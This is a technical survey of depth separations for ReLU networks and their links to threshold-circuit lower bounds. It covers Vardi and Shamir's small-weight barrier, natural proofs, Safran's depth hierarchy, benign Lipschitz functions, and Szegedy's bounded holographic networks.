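When a network only has to approximate a function, and the inputs and the function's values are moderately bounded, exponentially large weights save at most a constant factor in depth. Researchers know much less about extra layers under the same conditions. Three-layer networks can be exponentially smaller than two-layer ones, but nobody has proved that a larger constant depth can reduce the size further by more than a polynomial factor. Proving such a gap from depth four onwards would also solve open problems about threshold circuits.

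### The small-weight theorem

Let f be a function of n real inputs drawn from some probability distribution. Networks of a given depth approximate f if, for every polynomial q, some network of that depth has width polynomial in n and mean squared error at most 1/q(n). Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, proved that if ReLU networks of constant depth k approximate f with arbitrary weights, then ReLU networks of depth 3k + 3 approximate it with weights of polynomial magnitude.

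The theorem requires the values of f to be at most polynomial in n, except where they contribute almost nothing to the average. Without this condition, large weights could be necessary for a trivial reason. For example, a constant-depth network of polynomial width can't output 2^n·x₁ if its weights are polynomial. There are also two conditions on the distribution:

- For every polynomial q, there is a polynomial R such that all coordinates lie between −R and R with probability at least 1 − 1/q(n).
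- If we fix all the coordinates but one, the probability density of the remaining coordinate is almost always at most polynomial in n.

The uniform distribution on a ball satisfies both conditions, and so does a Gaussian whose variance is at least 1/poly(n) in every direction. A second version of the theorem covers discrete inputs, including bits, that are multiples of 1/p between −R and R, where p and R are polynomials.

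A network with one real input shows why the theorem is plausible. The function

ReLU(2^n·x) − ReLU(2^n·x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2^(−n). If we replace 2^n with n³, the function changes only for x between 0 and 1/n³. When x is uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/n³, so the weight of 2^n was hardly useful. The condition on the density ensures that no distribution can make such a short interval important.

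### Why rounding the input is safe

In a deeper network, we can't simply shrink the weights one by one, because later layers may magnify the resulting differences. Vardi and Shamir instead round the input to a grid and build a new network that matches the original network's values at the grid points.

They first add a layer that clips the output N to the range from −B to B, where B bounds the values of f:

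ReLU(N + B) − ReLU(N − B) − B.

With B = 5, an output of 3 stays 3 and an output of 9 becomes 5. Clipping never increases the error because f lies in this range.

A network with huge weights can be extremely steep, so rounding its input even slightly may change the output completely. But if the output has a limited range, each steep stretch must be short. Suppose we round one coordinate at a time. As that coordinate changes, the output is a piecewise-linear function of a single variable. At constant depth and polynomial width, this function has only polynomially many pieces, by the same counting argument that showed shallow networks need great width to produce a sawtooth.

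For example, take 100 inputs, uniform between 0 and 1, and a network whose output lies between −1 and 1 and has at most 1,000 pieces along any such line. Call a piece steep if its slope exceeds 10⁷ in absolute value. The output can change by at most 2 on a piece, so a steep piece has length at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. If we round to multiples of 10⁻¹⁰, a coordinate moves by at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. It can touch a steep piece only if it starts in one or right next to one, and this has probability at most

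1,000 × (2 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.0002.

The probability that at least one of the 100 coordinates touches a steep piece is at most about 0.02. If none does, each move changes the output by at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10⁷ = 0.0005, and all 100 moves together change it by at most 0.05. A higher limit on the slope and a finer grid can make both the probability and the total change smaller than any chosen 1/poly(n). If a coordinate does touch a steep piece, clipping limits how much the output changes.

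A ReLU network can't round every input correctly, because it computes a continuous function and rounding jumps from one grid point to the next. It can round all inputs correctly except those very close to a jump, which again have small probability.

### Arithmetic with threshold gates

There are finitely many grid points, so short weights are enough to reproduce the network's values there. Vardi and Shamir adapt Maass's argument by writing a system of linear inequalities that covers all the grid points. This system has a solution with polynomially many bits per weight. Maass only had to keep a Boolean output on the correct side of a threshold, whereas here the new network's output has to stay within 1/poly(n) of the original's.

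These weights can still be exponentially large. To remove them, Vardi and Shamir build a new network that converts each grid point to binary. It carries out the old network's arithmetic on these digits instead of on the outputs of single neurons, using threshold gates with small weights. The digits of the old weights become constants in the circuit.

Multiplying a number by a fixed weight means adding shifted copies of it. Siu and Roychowdhury showed that two layers of majority gates can add polynomially many numbers. One more layer can apply the ReLU by setting all the digits to 0 if the sign is negative. So three layers of threshold gates can simulate one ReLU layer, which is why the depth roughly triples.

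Finally, the network turns the binary digits back into a real number by adding them up with weights equal to their place values. None of these weights exceeds B, because the output is at most B in absolute value. Replacing the threshold gates with pairs of ReLU neurons gives a ReLU network of depth 3k + 3 with polynomial weights. The weights could also be constant, since copies of a neuron can replace a large weight. The network's size grows exponentially with k, so the theorem is useful only at constant depth.

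### What a depth separation would prove

The construction was meant to show that large weights are unnecessary, but it also shows why depth separations are hard to prove. In the new network, all layers except the first and last form a threshold circuit.

Suppose that networks of depth k′ approximate f but networks of depth k do not, for constants k′ > k ≥ 4. The construction turns a network of depth k′ into one whose middle is a threshold circuit of depth 3k′ + 1. If some polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth k − 2 could compute the same thing, we could put it in the middle instead. Together with the first and last layers, this would give a ReLU network of depth

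1 + (k − 2) + 1 = k

that approximates f, which contradicts the assumption. So some function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 but none of depth k − 2.

| Depth k that is not enough for f | What follows for threshold circuits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | – |
| 4 | some constant depth is stronger than depth 2, with arbitrary weights | open |
| 5 | some constant depth is stronger than depth 3 | open |
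| 6 or more | some constant depth is stronger than depth k − 2 | open, with a further barrier |

The larger depth k′ can be any constant, so even a proof that depth 1,000 is more powerful than depth 4 would solve an open problem about threshold circuits.

If all the weights have to be polynomial, k = 4 is no longer an obstacle. The argument then leads to depth-two majority circuits, which Hajnal, Maass, Pudlák and colleagues already proved are weaker than depth-three majority circuits.

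The barrier also doesn't cover k = 3, but earlier methods are unlikely to work there. Eldan and Shamir proved in 2016 that some functions need exponential width at depth two but only polynomial width at depth three, whatever the weights. Their function depends on little more than the length of the input vector, and other separations use functions of a single coordinate. Vardi and Shamir proved that if any constant depth is enough for a function of either kind, three layers are enough. For functions of length, they assume that the input distribution also depends only on length. One hidden layer can approximate the squared length, because it is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. A second hidden layer can then approximate any function of the squared length that has polynomially many pieces.

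### Barriers for Boolean outputs

Krishnan and Mossel give a simpler barrier for networks that compute Boolean functions exactly. Suppose no ReLU network of depth s, polynomial width and polynomially many bits per weight computes f. Then no polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth s − 1 computes f either. If one did, we could use Muroga's bound to shorten its weights and replace each gate with two ReLU neurons, and the result would be a ReLU network of depth s. (Krishnan and Mossel state this with a constant factor between the depths, because they don't merge the subtractions into the next layer.)

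If s can grow with n, however slowly, then f is outside TC0. Proving this for an explicit function would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Unlike Vardi and Shamir's result, this barrier requires neither assumptions about distributions nor a deeper network that succeeds.

Razborov and Rudich's natural-proofs barrier explains why such lower bounds are so difficult. They observed that most known proofs identify a property of Boolean functions with three features:

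- No function with small circuits of the given kind has the property.
- A noticeable fraction of all functions have it.
- An algorithm can check it in time polynomial in the length of the truth table.

For example, one way to prove that small constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute parity is to show that every function they compute becomes constant when we fix most of its inputs in a suitable way. Parity never becomes constant this way, and neither does a typical random function.

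A natural property would break pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and are easy to compute, but which no efficient algorithm can tell apart from random functions. Suppose small threshold circuits can compute such a function on n bits, and that breaking it takes time 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0. If we fix all but m = n^(c/2) of the input bits to 0, the remaining truth table has 2^m entries, so checking the property takes time 2^(O(m)), far below 2^(n^c). Random functions often have the property, but the restricted pseudorandom function never does, because its circuits are still polynomial in m. The check therefore distinguishes the two in less time than we assumed was necessary.

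Naor and Reingold, and Krause and Lucks, constructed candidate pseudorandom functions that depth-four threshold circuits with polynomial size and weights can compute. If these functions are secure, no natural proof can give super-polynomial lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth four or more. No such barrier is known at depth three. Krishnan and Mossel's lower bound for products of square roots isn't a natural proof, because it concerns exact real outputs rather than truth tables.

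### Exponential savings at every depth

One way around Vardi and Shamir's barrier is to drop their conditions on the distribution. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, did this to prove that each additional layer can save exponentially many neurons. For every k ≥ 2, he constructs a function with values between 0 and 1 that a ReLU network of depth k + 1 and width O(n⁴) computes exactly. Any network of depth k and width at most

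2^n / (2n(k − 1))

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights. For n = 50 and k = 4, that width is about 3.8 × 10¹².

The construction starts from the function ReLU(1 − |x₁|) on a cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The best affine approximation to this function is the constant 1/2, and its mean squared error of 1/12 is the lower bound for depth one.

To add a layer, Safran places 2^n tiny copies of the previous function near the corners of a hypercube. The deeper network uses its first hidden layer to find the input's position within its copy and magnify it, so the other layers only have to compute the previous function once.

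A shallower network can't use its first layer in this way unless it is very wide. Each neuron in the first layer bends along a hyperplane, and is linear on either side. Safran shifts the corners slightly so that no hyperplane passes through more than n of the copies. (Without the shift, a hyperplane could pass through half of them, such as four of the eight corners of an ordinary cube.) A first layer with w neurons therefore bends in at most wn copies. In every other copy it is linear and can merge with the second layer, leaving a network with one layer fewer to approximate the previous function. Repeating this k − 1 times gives an error of at least

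(1/12) · (1 − wn/2^n)^(k−1),

which is at least 1/24 for the widths in the theorem.

The shift works only if the copies have sides of about 2^(−O(n³)). Safran scales everything up so that the function's slope never exceeds 1, which puts all the inputs at a distance of about 2^(Θ(n³)) from the origin and violates Vardi and Shamir's first condition. Shrinking the inputs back into a ball of constant radius concentrates the probability in tiny cubes, which violates the second condition, and makes the function exponentially steep. Telgarsky's sawtooth also depends on an exponential slope. Nobody knows whether a similar hierarchy exists at a polynomial scale. Safran suggests trying to separate depth four from depth three first, since the barrier doesn't apply there.

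For exact computation, Safran separates ReLU networks with two hidden layers from those with three, without an exponential scale. His function has values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 2√n. A network with three hidden layers and polynomial width computes it, but a network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(n−1)/n neurons in its first layer to match it on the cube. Two months later, Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute every continuous piecewise-linear function, but by Safran's theorem such a network may have to be exponentially wide.

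The proof relies on points where the function behaves like max(0, x, y) does at the origin. A network with one hidden layer can't reproduce this behaviour, even in a tiny neighbourhood. So at each of these points, a network with two hidden layers must have a first-layer neuron that bends. Otherwise the first layer would be linear near that point and could merge with the second. Safran's function has 2^(n−1) of these points, and no hyperplane contains more than n of them. The argument gives no lower bound for approximation.

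### Lower bounds at depths two and three

The known lower bounds for depth-two threshold circuits depend strongly on the weights. Some, such as the one for the inner product function, are exponential when the bottom gates have small weights. Chattopadhyay and Mande note that Razborov and Sherstov proved exponential bounds for THR of MAJ circuits even for functions that three layers of AND and OR gates can compute.

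Bun and Juvekar (2026), in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, give a function F that a threshold gate on top of polynomially many two-input AND gates can compute. Joining two copies of F, on separate inputs, with one more AND gate gives a function that requires THR of MAJ circuits of size 2^(Ω(√n)).

If both layers can have large weights, the lower bounds are only polynomial. In *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, Kane and Williams proved lower bounds of about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires for a function in P. These bounds also hold for THR of THR circuits, even those that compute the function correctly on only slightly more than half of the inputs.

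*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, March 2026) raised the lower bound to n^(2.5−ε) gates for every ε > 0. For n = 1,000, the increase is from about 32,000 gates to almost 32 million, ignoring constants and smaller factors. However, the new bound is for a function that is harder to compute. The function is in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) with an oracle that instantly answers any question in NP.

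The proof uses Ryan Williams's method of deriving lower bounds from algorithms. The algorithm has to estimate the fraction of inputs that a circuit accepts, in somewhat less time than trying all 2^n inputs would take. If every function in E^NP had small circuits of the given kind, a machine could guess a circuit that describes a long computation and use the algorithm to check it. This would be faster than the time hierarchy theorem allows, so some function in E^NP has no such circuits.

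Earlier algorithms by Tamaki and by Alman, Chan and Williams replace the top gate with a random polynomial in the outputs of the bottom gates. With m bottom gates, the polynomial has degree about √m. The degree has to stay below n, so these algorithms work only for circuits with fewer than about n² gates.

Chen and colleagues first fix almost all of the input bits. For most ways of fixing them, only about a 1/√n fraction of the bottom gates still depend on the remaining bits, as in Kane and Williams's proof. A circuit with n^(2.5−ε) gates then has fewer than n² left, and the degree is small enough again. There are almost 2^n ways to fix the bits, but they show that about n^(10·log n) polynomials cover all the cases, so the algorithm can compute a table of results in advance and look up the right one each time.

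*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (Nag, September 2026) adapts this proof to count wires. If a circuit has W wires from the inputs and almost all the inputs are fixed, only slightly more than W/n wires still carry a free bit. Those wires can reach fewer than n² gates if W is somewhat below n³, so the lower bound on wires is about n³. Oded Goldreich objected that the paper was very hard to read and gave Chen and colleagues too little credit. Nag rewrote it and checked one of its main theorems in Lean, taking nine published results as given. Nag raised the exponent for wires to 3.5 in a follow-up that month.

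The table shows the main lower bounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Circuits | Lower bound | Hard function |
|---|---|---|
| MAJ of MAJ, THR of MAJ | exponential size | inner product |
| THR of THR | n^1.5 gates, n^2.5 wires | one in P |
| THR of THR | n^2.5 gates, n^3.5 wires | one in E^NP |
| MAJ of THR of THR | n^1.5 gates, n^2.5 wires | one in P |
| Threshold circuits of constant depth d | n^(1+ε) wires, where ε depends on d | parity |
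| Threshold circuits of any depth | about n gates | inner product |

### Circuits in which few gates fire

Stronger bounds are possible if only a few gates output 1 at the same time. Uchizawa and Abe call the largest number of gates that do so on any input the energy of the circuit. Consider a function of two n-bit strings, and write its values in a table with a row for each first string and a column for each second string. They proved that if a threshold circuit of size s, depth d and energy e computes the function with integer weights of at most w, the logarithm of the table's rank is at most of order

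e · d · (log s + log w + log n).

The idea is to write the function as a sum over all possible sets of active gates. Suppose a layer has gates a, b and c, and at most two of them output 1 on any input. Then

1 − (a + b + c) + (ab + ac + bc)

is 1 if none of them is active and 0 otherwise. In general, the formula needs products of at most e gates, even if the layer has thousands. Once we fix the outputs of the earlier layers, each gate compares a number that depends on the first string with one that depends on the second. These numbers take few values if the weights are small, so the gate's table has low rank. Multiplying the number of terms by their ranks, layer by layer, gives the bound.

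For the inner product function, the rank is almost 2^n, so e · d · (log s + log w + log n) must be at least of order n. If the depth and the energy are both n^(1/3) and the weights are polynomial, the size must be at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/3))), which is exponential, but the depth here grows with n. At constant depth, with polynomial size and weights, the inequality shows only that some input must activate at least about n/log n gates.

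### Any constant depth

Without a limit on energy, the known lower bounds for threshold circuits of arbitrary constant depth are barely more than linear. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that parity needs n^(1+ε) wires, where ε shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 with each additional layer. Their bound is essentially tight, so proving a much larger one requires a different function.

An extra layer can provably reduce the number of wires a circuit needs. Hatami, Hoza, Tal and Tell showed in 2023 that for every constant d, some function can be computed by a circuit of AND and OR gates with depth d + 1 and O(n) wires, but any threshold circuit of depth d that computes it needs at least n^(1+ε) wires, where ε > 0 depends on d. No one has yet proved a depth hierarchy for threshold circuits of polynomial size.

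The advances of autumn 2026 did not change this. OpenAI found an explicit function that, for every constant c, needs more than 2^(c√n) gates in depth-three circuits of the form OR of ANDs of ORs. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes this as breaking a four-decade-old barrier, but the result concerns AC0 circuits, not threshold circuits. In *All reports in year 2026* (2026), from the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), the field's main preprint archive, none of the last 48 entries up to 21 November reports a super-polynomial lower bound for TC0 in its title or the opening of its abstract.

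However, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that bounds slightly stronger than n^(1+ε) for certain problems would separate TC^0 from NC^1, which would be a breakthrough. One such problem is multiplying n permutations of five objects.

Suppose threshold circuits of some constant depth could multiply m permutations with about m² wires. Applying such a circuit directly to 32,768 permutations would take about a billion wires. We could use far fewer wires by multiplying the permutations in blocks and making the blocks larger as fewer permutations remain.

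| Round | Permutations left | Block size | Blocks | Wires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 2 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 4 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 1 | 65,536 |

This takes about 262,000 wires at four times the depth. With r rounds, each round has n^(1+1/(2^r − 1)) wires, so the exponent approaches 1 exponentially fast as the depth grows. The same happens, but more slowly, if the original circuit has any other polynomial number of wires.

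So if TC0 circuits can multiply permutations, they can do it with n^(1+c^(−d)) wires at every large enough depth d, for some constant c > 1. A proof that no c > 1 works would show that TC0 and NC^1 differ. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved a lower bound of this form, but with c fixed at about 2.4, and nobody has brought that constant closer to 1 for permutations or any other problem as hard as any in NC^1.

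## What changes when the Lipschitz constant is bounded?

A bound on the Lipschitz constant can apply to the function a network has to approximate or to the network itself. If the function's Lipschitz constant is polynomially bounded, the known depth lower bounds no longer apply, and proving new ones from depth four onwards would solve open problems about threshold circuits. A constant bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is much more restrictive. If the network's weights and depth are similarly bounded, it cannot compute even the OR of all its inputs.

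Bounding a function's Lipschitz constant by 1 or more rules out no 0/1-valued function on bit strings, not even parity, because two different bit strings are at least a distance 1 apart. The bound matters for real inputs, where it rules out functions like Telgarsky's sawtooth.

### Benign functions

Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, call a function f from [0, 1]^n to [0, 1] benign if it meets two conditions:

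- Its Lipschitz constant is at most polynomial in n.
- Some algorithm computes f(x) to within 1/poly(n) in time exponential in n, given O(log n) bits of each coordinate.

These conditions are mild. In image recognition, for example, slightly changing the pixels shouldn't change the correct answer greatly. Any practical function also needs far less than exponential time to compute.

Vardi and colleagues prove that if polynomial-size networks of some constant depth k ≥ 4 cannot approximate some benign function, then EXP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^poly(n), is not contained in TC0 at depth k − 2. As in the Vardi–Shamir theorem, approximation means a mean squared error below any chosen 1/poly(n). The inputs can follow any distribution in which each coordinate, taken alone, has at most polynomial density.

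To prove this, we assume that threshold circuits of depth k − 2 can solve every problem in EXP, and build a network of depth k that approximates f. For example, with 100 inputs and a Lipschitz constant of 10, rounding every coordinate down to 16 binary places changes f by at most 10 · √100 / 2^16 ≈ 0.0015, so 1,600 bits determine the value of f to within about 0.0015. An exponential-time algorithm can compute the digits of f from these bits, so by assumption a threshold circuit of depth k − 2 can too. As in the Vardi–Shamir argument, adding a first layer that reads the bits and an output neuron that turns the digits back into a number gives a network of depth k.

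The Lipschitz bound keeps the first layer small because the network needs only O(log n) binary places of each input. A single hidden layer computes a binary digit by building a step at every point where the digit changes, which can take 2^16 steps for 16 places. With O(log n) places, the number of steps is polynomial in n. As before, the layer gets a digit wrong only on the rare inputs that are very close to a step.

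Nobody has proved that EXP is not contained in depth-two TC0. The best lower bound at that depth, about n^2.5 gates, is by Chen and colleagues for a function in E^NP, a class not known to lie inside EXP. For k ≥ 6, the natural-proofs barrier also applies. If a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the benign function, the conclusion is stronger because P replaces EXP.

This barrier is broader than the Vardi–Shamir theorem, which applies only to functions that a deeper network of constant depth can approximate. The barrier applies even if no network can approximate the function, so even a proof that polynomial depth is better than depth four for benign functions would solve an open problem. There is no such barrier below depth four, and Daniely's function sin(½πn³‖x‖), which separates depth two from depth three, is benign.

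### A hard function that nobody can compute

We can prove lower bounds if we drop either the Lipschitz bound or the condition on computing time. If we drop the Lipschitz bound, one example is the n-fold sawtooth of one coordinate, which is easy to compute but which polynomial-size networks of constant depth cannot approximate. If we drop the condition on computing time, a counting argument shows that there is a 1-Lipschitz function that no polynomial-size network with polynomially many bits per weight can approximate, whatever the network's depth.

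The argument uses a small cube at each of the 2^n corners of [0, 1]^n, containing the points within 1/4 of the corner in every coordinate. Each corner is labeled 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) possible labelings. Given a labeling, let f be 1/4 on the cubes labeled 1, fall to 0 with slope 1 outside them, and be 0 everywhere else, including on the cubes labeled 0. The cubes are at least 1/2 apart, so the slopes don't overlap and f is 1-Lipschitz.

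Draw the input uniformly from the cubes, and suppose that one network approximates two of these functions with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 each. The two functions then differ by at most 0.1 in the same sense. If their labels differ at a fraction q of the corners, their root-mean-square difference is √q/4, so q is at most 0.16. At most 2^(0.64 · 2^n) labellings lie that close to any given one. Covering all the labellings therefore takes at least 2^(0.36 · 2^n) networks, and some of these networks need at least 0.36 · 2^n bits to write down. For n = 50, that is about 4 × 10^14 bits. (Vardi and colleagues use an error of 1/n, but the argument also works for a constant error.)

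The proof doesn't identify a hard function. We could check the labellings in order until we find one that no small network fits, but this search takes doubly exponential time, so the resulting function is not known to be benign.

### Size without a limit on depth

If depth is unlimited, the barrier extends to much steeper functions, with Lipschitz constants up to 2^poly(n), provided an exponential-time algorithm can compute them from polynomially many bits per coordinate. Vardi and colleagues prove that if polynomial-size networks can't approximate such a function, then EXP is not contained in P/poly. The proof is similar, but one layer can no longer extract all the bits, so the network uses deep sawtooth subnetworks to extract them. Lower bounds become provable again for even steeper functions. For example, no polynomial-size network can approximate a sawtooth composed with itself n^(log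 n) times.

For benign functions computable in polynomial time, the barrier starts just above linear size. If networks with O(n log² n) neurons can't approximate such a function, then some problem in P has no threshold circuits of linear size. The n log² n comes from reading O(log n) bits from each of n coordinates, with O(log n) neurons per bit. Go Check Yourself derived a circuit bound for element distinctness from OpenAI's result, but that bound covers only two-input gates. A single threshold gate can read all n inputs, so the bound does not settle whether P contains a problem with no linear-size threshold circuits.

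The known lower bounds are close to this limit. Vardi and colleagues prove that ReLU networks need at least on the order of n neurons to compute the inner product of two n-bit strings, and O(n) are enough. In their proof, two people each know one of the strings and work out together, neuron by neuron, which ReLUs are active. Once they know this for all earlier neurons, the next neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the input bits. Each person can add up their own part, and a single comparison of two real numbers determines the sign. The lower bound follows because computing the inner product takes on the order of n such comparisons, and each neuron accounts for only one.

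The argument works at every depth, so the sigmoid network that computes the inner product with O(√(n log n)) neurons has an advantage over all ReLU networks, not only those of constant depth.

Approximation needs almost as many neurons. A root-mean-square error of 1/20 over all pairs of strings means that rounding the output gives the wrong answer on at most 1% of them. But those could be exactly the pairs we care about. To get around this, choose random strings x′ and y′ and use the identity

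⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨x + x′, y + y′⟩ + ⟨x + x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y + y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y′⟩ (mod 2),

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product. Each pair on the right is uniformly random, so the network is right on all four with probability at least 96%, whatever x and y are. Approximating the function is therefore nearly as hard as computing it, and takes at least on the order of n/log n neurons.

Vardi and colleagues turn this into a result about benign functions by extending the inner product from the corners of the cube to a 4-Lipschitz function on the whole cube. A network can approximate this function with O(n) neurons, but not with substantially fewer than n/log n.

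### Depth two and depth three at a constant scale

Benign functions can still become steeper as n grows, and known separations of depth two from depth three relied on this. For example, *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) uses the function sin(4π√n · ‖x‖²) with Gaussian inputs. At a typical distance of √n from the origin, the function's slope reaches 8πn, which is about 2,500 for a hundred inputs. At a small fixed error, a width of order n^3.5 is enough for depth-three networks, but depth-two networks with weights of order n need a width of at least about 2^(n/4)/n². Bortolotto and colleagues checked all their results in Lean.

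We can make such a function flatter by stretching the input space, which enlarges the domain, or by shrinking the output, which makes the lower bound hold only for smaller errors. If we scale Daniely's function so that its Lipschitz constant on the unit ball does not grow with n, the lower bound covers only errors below order n^(−3), or about one in a million for n = 100 inputs. It was therefore unclear whether the number of inputs alone could make a function hard for depth-two networks to approximate.

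*Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) proves a depth separation at constant error for a function with a constant Lipschitz constant and inputs in the unit ball. A depth-two network with weights of at most C has a mean squared error above 1/400 unless its width is at least exp(Ω(n))/poly(C). For comparison, always answering 1/2 gives an error of 1/4. The result covers threshold gates and all activations with a constant Lipschitz constant.

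The function is again the inner product of two n-bit strings. Each pair of strings is a corner of a cube in 2n dimensions, and the cube has to shrink by a factor of order √n to fit inside the unit ball. Neighbouring corners are then so close that the function would need a slope of order √n. Safran and colleagues therefore add another 2n coordinates to move the corners apart. A ball of radius 0.8 in 2n dimensions can hold 2^(2n) points at least 0.4 apart, so each corner is combined with a different point. The inputs lie in tiny cubes around the combined points, and the function is constant on each cube, so its slope need not exceed about 3.6.

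A depth-three ReLU network of width 2n computes the function exactly on these inputs. Let u and v be two matching coordinates, one from each string, scaled so that a 0 becomes a number between 0 and 1/4 and a 1 becomes a number between 3/4 and 1. Then

ReLU(4u + 4v − 5) − ReLU(4u + 4v − 6)

is 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer computes the parity of the total with the alternating sum of ReLUs from the four-bit example.

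The proof of the lower bound converts a small depth-two network that approximates this function into a small threshold circuit for the inner product.

1. Some fixed position within the tiny cubes gives at most the average error, so we can replace each cube with a point. If the extra coordinates are paired with the corners at random, they tell a small network almost nothing about the answer. This leaves a network that approximates the inner product on bit strings.
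2. The identity with x′ and y′ makes the answer right on every input. A depth-two network can't add four answers modulo 2, so Safran and colleagues join the four pairs into one pair of longer strings, whose inner product is the required sum. They add random bits that don't change the answer and shuffle the positions, which makes the new pair look almost uniformly random. The output neuron averages over many random choices. Flipping and reordering bits only changes the first layer's weights, so the depth stays at two.
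3. A staircase of threshold gates replaces each neuron, and a threshold gate replaces the output neuron. The result is a depth-two threshold circuit with limited weights that computes the inner product, and such a circuit must be exponentially large.

The limit on the weights comes from the last step, because no exponential lower bound is known for THR of THR circuits. Eldan and Shamir's separation has no such limit, but its input distribution has heavy tails. Safran's hierarchy also allows arbitrary weights, and its inputs lie in a bounded region, but that region is exponentially far from the origin. No one knows whether a separation can avoid all these restrictions at once.

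Whether polynomial width is enough at depth two also depends on the input distribution. Daniel Hsu and colleagues showed that if the inputs are uniform on a cube with sides of constant length, depth-two networks of polynomial width can approximate every function with a bounded Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy. The separation of Safran and colleagues is possible only because its inputs cluster around exponentially many points. A separation also requires a function that depends on more than the length of the input when the Lipschitz constant, the radius and the error are all constant, because depth-two networks of polynomial width can approximate functions of the length alone in that case.

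### Bounding the network itself

The networks so far could be as steep as they liked, even when the function was not. Szegedy (2026), in *Holographic Functions and Neural Networks*, limits the network instead. The input is n bits and the output is a number between 0 and 1. For some constant K that doesn't depend on n,

- there are at most K neurons,
- the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias add up to at most K,
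- each activation is K-Lipschitz and has values between 0 and 1.

A neuron may still read all n inputs, but its weights are then at most K/n on average.

Szegedy gives two other descriptions of the functions these networks can approximate, and proves that all three are equivalent. In the first, the function is close to a polynomial of bounded degree, with bounded coefficients, in a bounded number of weighted sums of the input bits. The second is what Szegedy calls the holographic property. A function f is (k, ε)-holographic if we can estimate f(x) to within ε, with probability at least 1 − ε, from k randomly chosen bits of x. We choose the k positions independently, from distributions that don't depend on x, and the estimate may use the positions as well as the bits. Converting between the three descriptions changes K, k and ε, but by amounts that don't depend on n.

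A weighted average shows how sampling works. Let f(x) = μ₁x₁ + … + μₙxₙ, where the weights μᵢ are positive and add up to 1. We pick r positions, choosing position i with probability μᵢ each time, and average the bits we find there. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average misses f(x) by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−0.02r). For a failure probability of 0.1, we need r ≥ ln(20)/0.02, or 150 samples. The number is the same for a thousand bits and for a billion. (Szegedy's general lemma also allows negative weights, which doubles the range of each sample and raises the number to about 600.)

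We can estimate the weighted sum in a first-layer neuron in the same way, by choosing inputs with probability proportional to the absolute values of their weights. Later neurons also depend on earlier ones, so we estimate those first, with fresh samples and higher accuracy. To estimate a neuron to within τ, it is enough to estimate each earlier neuron to within τ/(2K²). With at most K neurons, the total number of samples depends only on K and the desired accuracy.

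**From samples to polynomials.** Averaging the estimate over all possible choices of positions gives a function F that is within 2ε of f. F is a polynomial of degree k in the input bits, but it can have about n^k unrelated coefficients. A relative of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem about large graphs, lets us divide the n positions into a bounded number of groups and replace the coefficients with averages over groups. The resulting polynomial depends only on weighted sums of the bits in each group. For two samples and ε = 0.1, the proof allows up to 2^12,800 groups.

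In the network that evaluates the polynomial, the first layer computes the weighted sums and scales them to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes the product of two such numbers as a combination of three squares, as networks with squaring neurons did earlier. Three neurons compute the squares and a fourth combines them. A final neuron adds up the terms of the polynomial and clips the total to between 0 and 1.

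### Why parity is excluded

Flipping any single bit of x changes the parity. If the sample doesn't include that bit, the estimate stays the same, so it must be wrong for x or for the flipped string. For ε below 1/2, each bit must therefore be in the sample with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and k must be at least (1 − 2ε)n. With an error of 0.1, computing the parity of a thousand bits takes at least 800 samples.

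The same argument applies to every function whose values are only 0 and 1. Any bit that ever affects the answer must be in the sample with probability at least 1 − 2ε, so the function depends on at most k/(1 − 2ε) bits. The Boolean functions that bounded networks compute are therefore exactly those in NC0, the class below AC0 in which each output depends on a constant number of inputs. Bounded networks cannot compute even the OR of n bits, since every bit affects the answer when all the others are 0.

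If the depth d is bounded, adding neurons does not let a network approximate Boolean functions that depend on arbitrarily many bits. A neuron's total sensitivity is the sum, over all n input bits, of the largest change in its output that flipping that bit can cause. This total is 1 for an input, and each layer multiplies it by at most K², with one factor of K from the weights and another from the activation. At the output it is therefore at most K^(2d), which is 64 for K = 2 and three layers. If a network is within 0.1 of a Boolean function, its output must change by at least 0.8 whenever the function's value changes, so the function depends on at most 64/0.8 = 80 bits.

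Functions with values between 0 and 1 can depend on all their inputs, as the weighted average does, but AC0 circuits can approximate these too. We can build polynomially many samples into the circuit, chosen so that for every input, most of them give a good estimate. Ajtai showed in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can distinguish strings with at least two thirds ones from strings with at most one third, which is enough to find what most of the estimates agree on.

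| Function of n bits | Bounded network | AC0 | TC0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| Fraction of ones, to within 0.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| OR of all bits | no | yes | yes |
| Parity, majority | no | no | yes |

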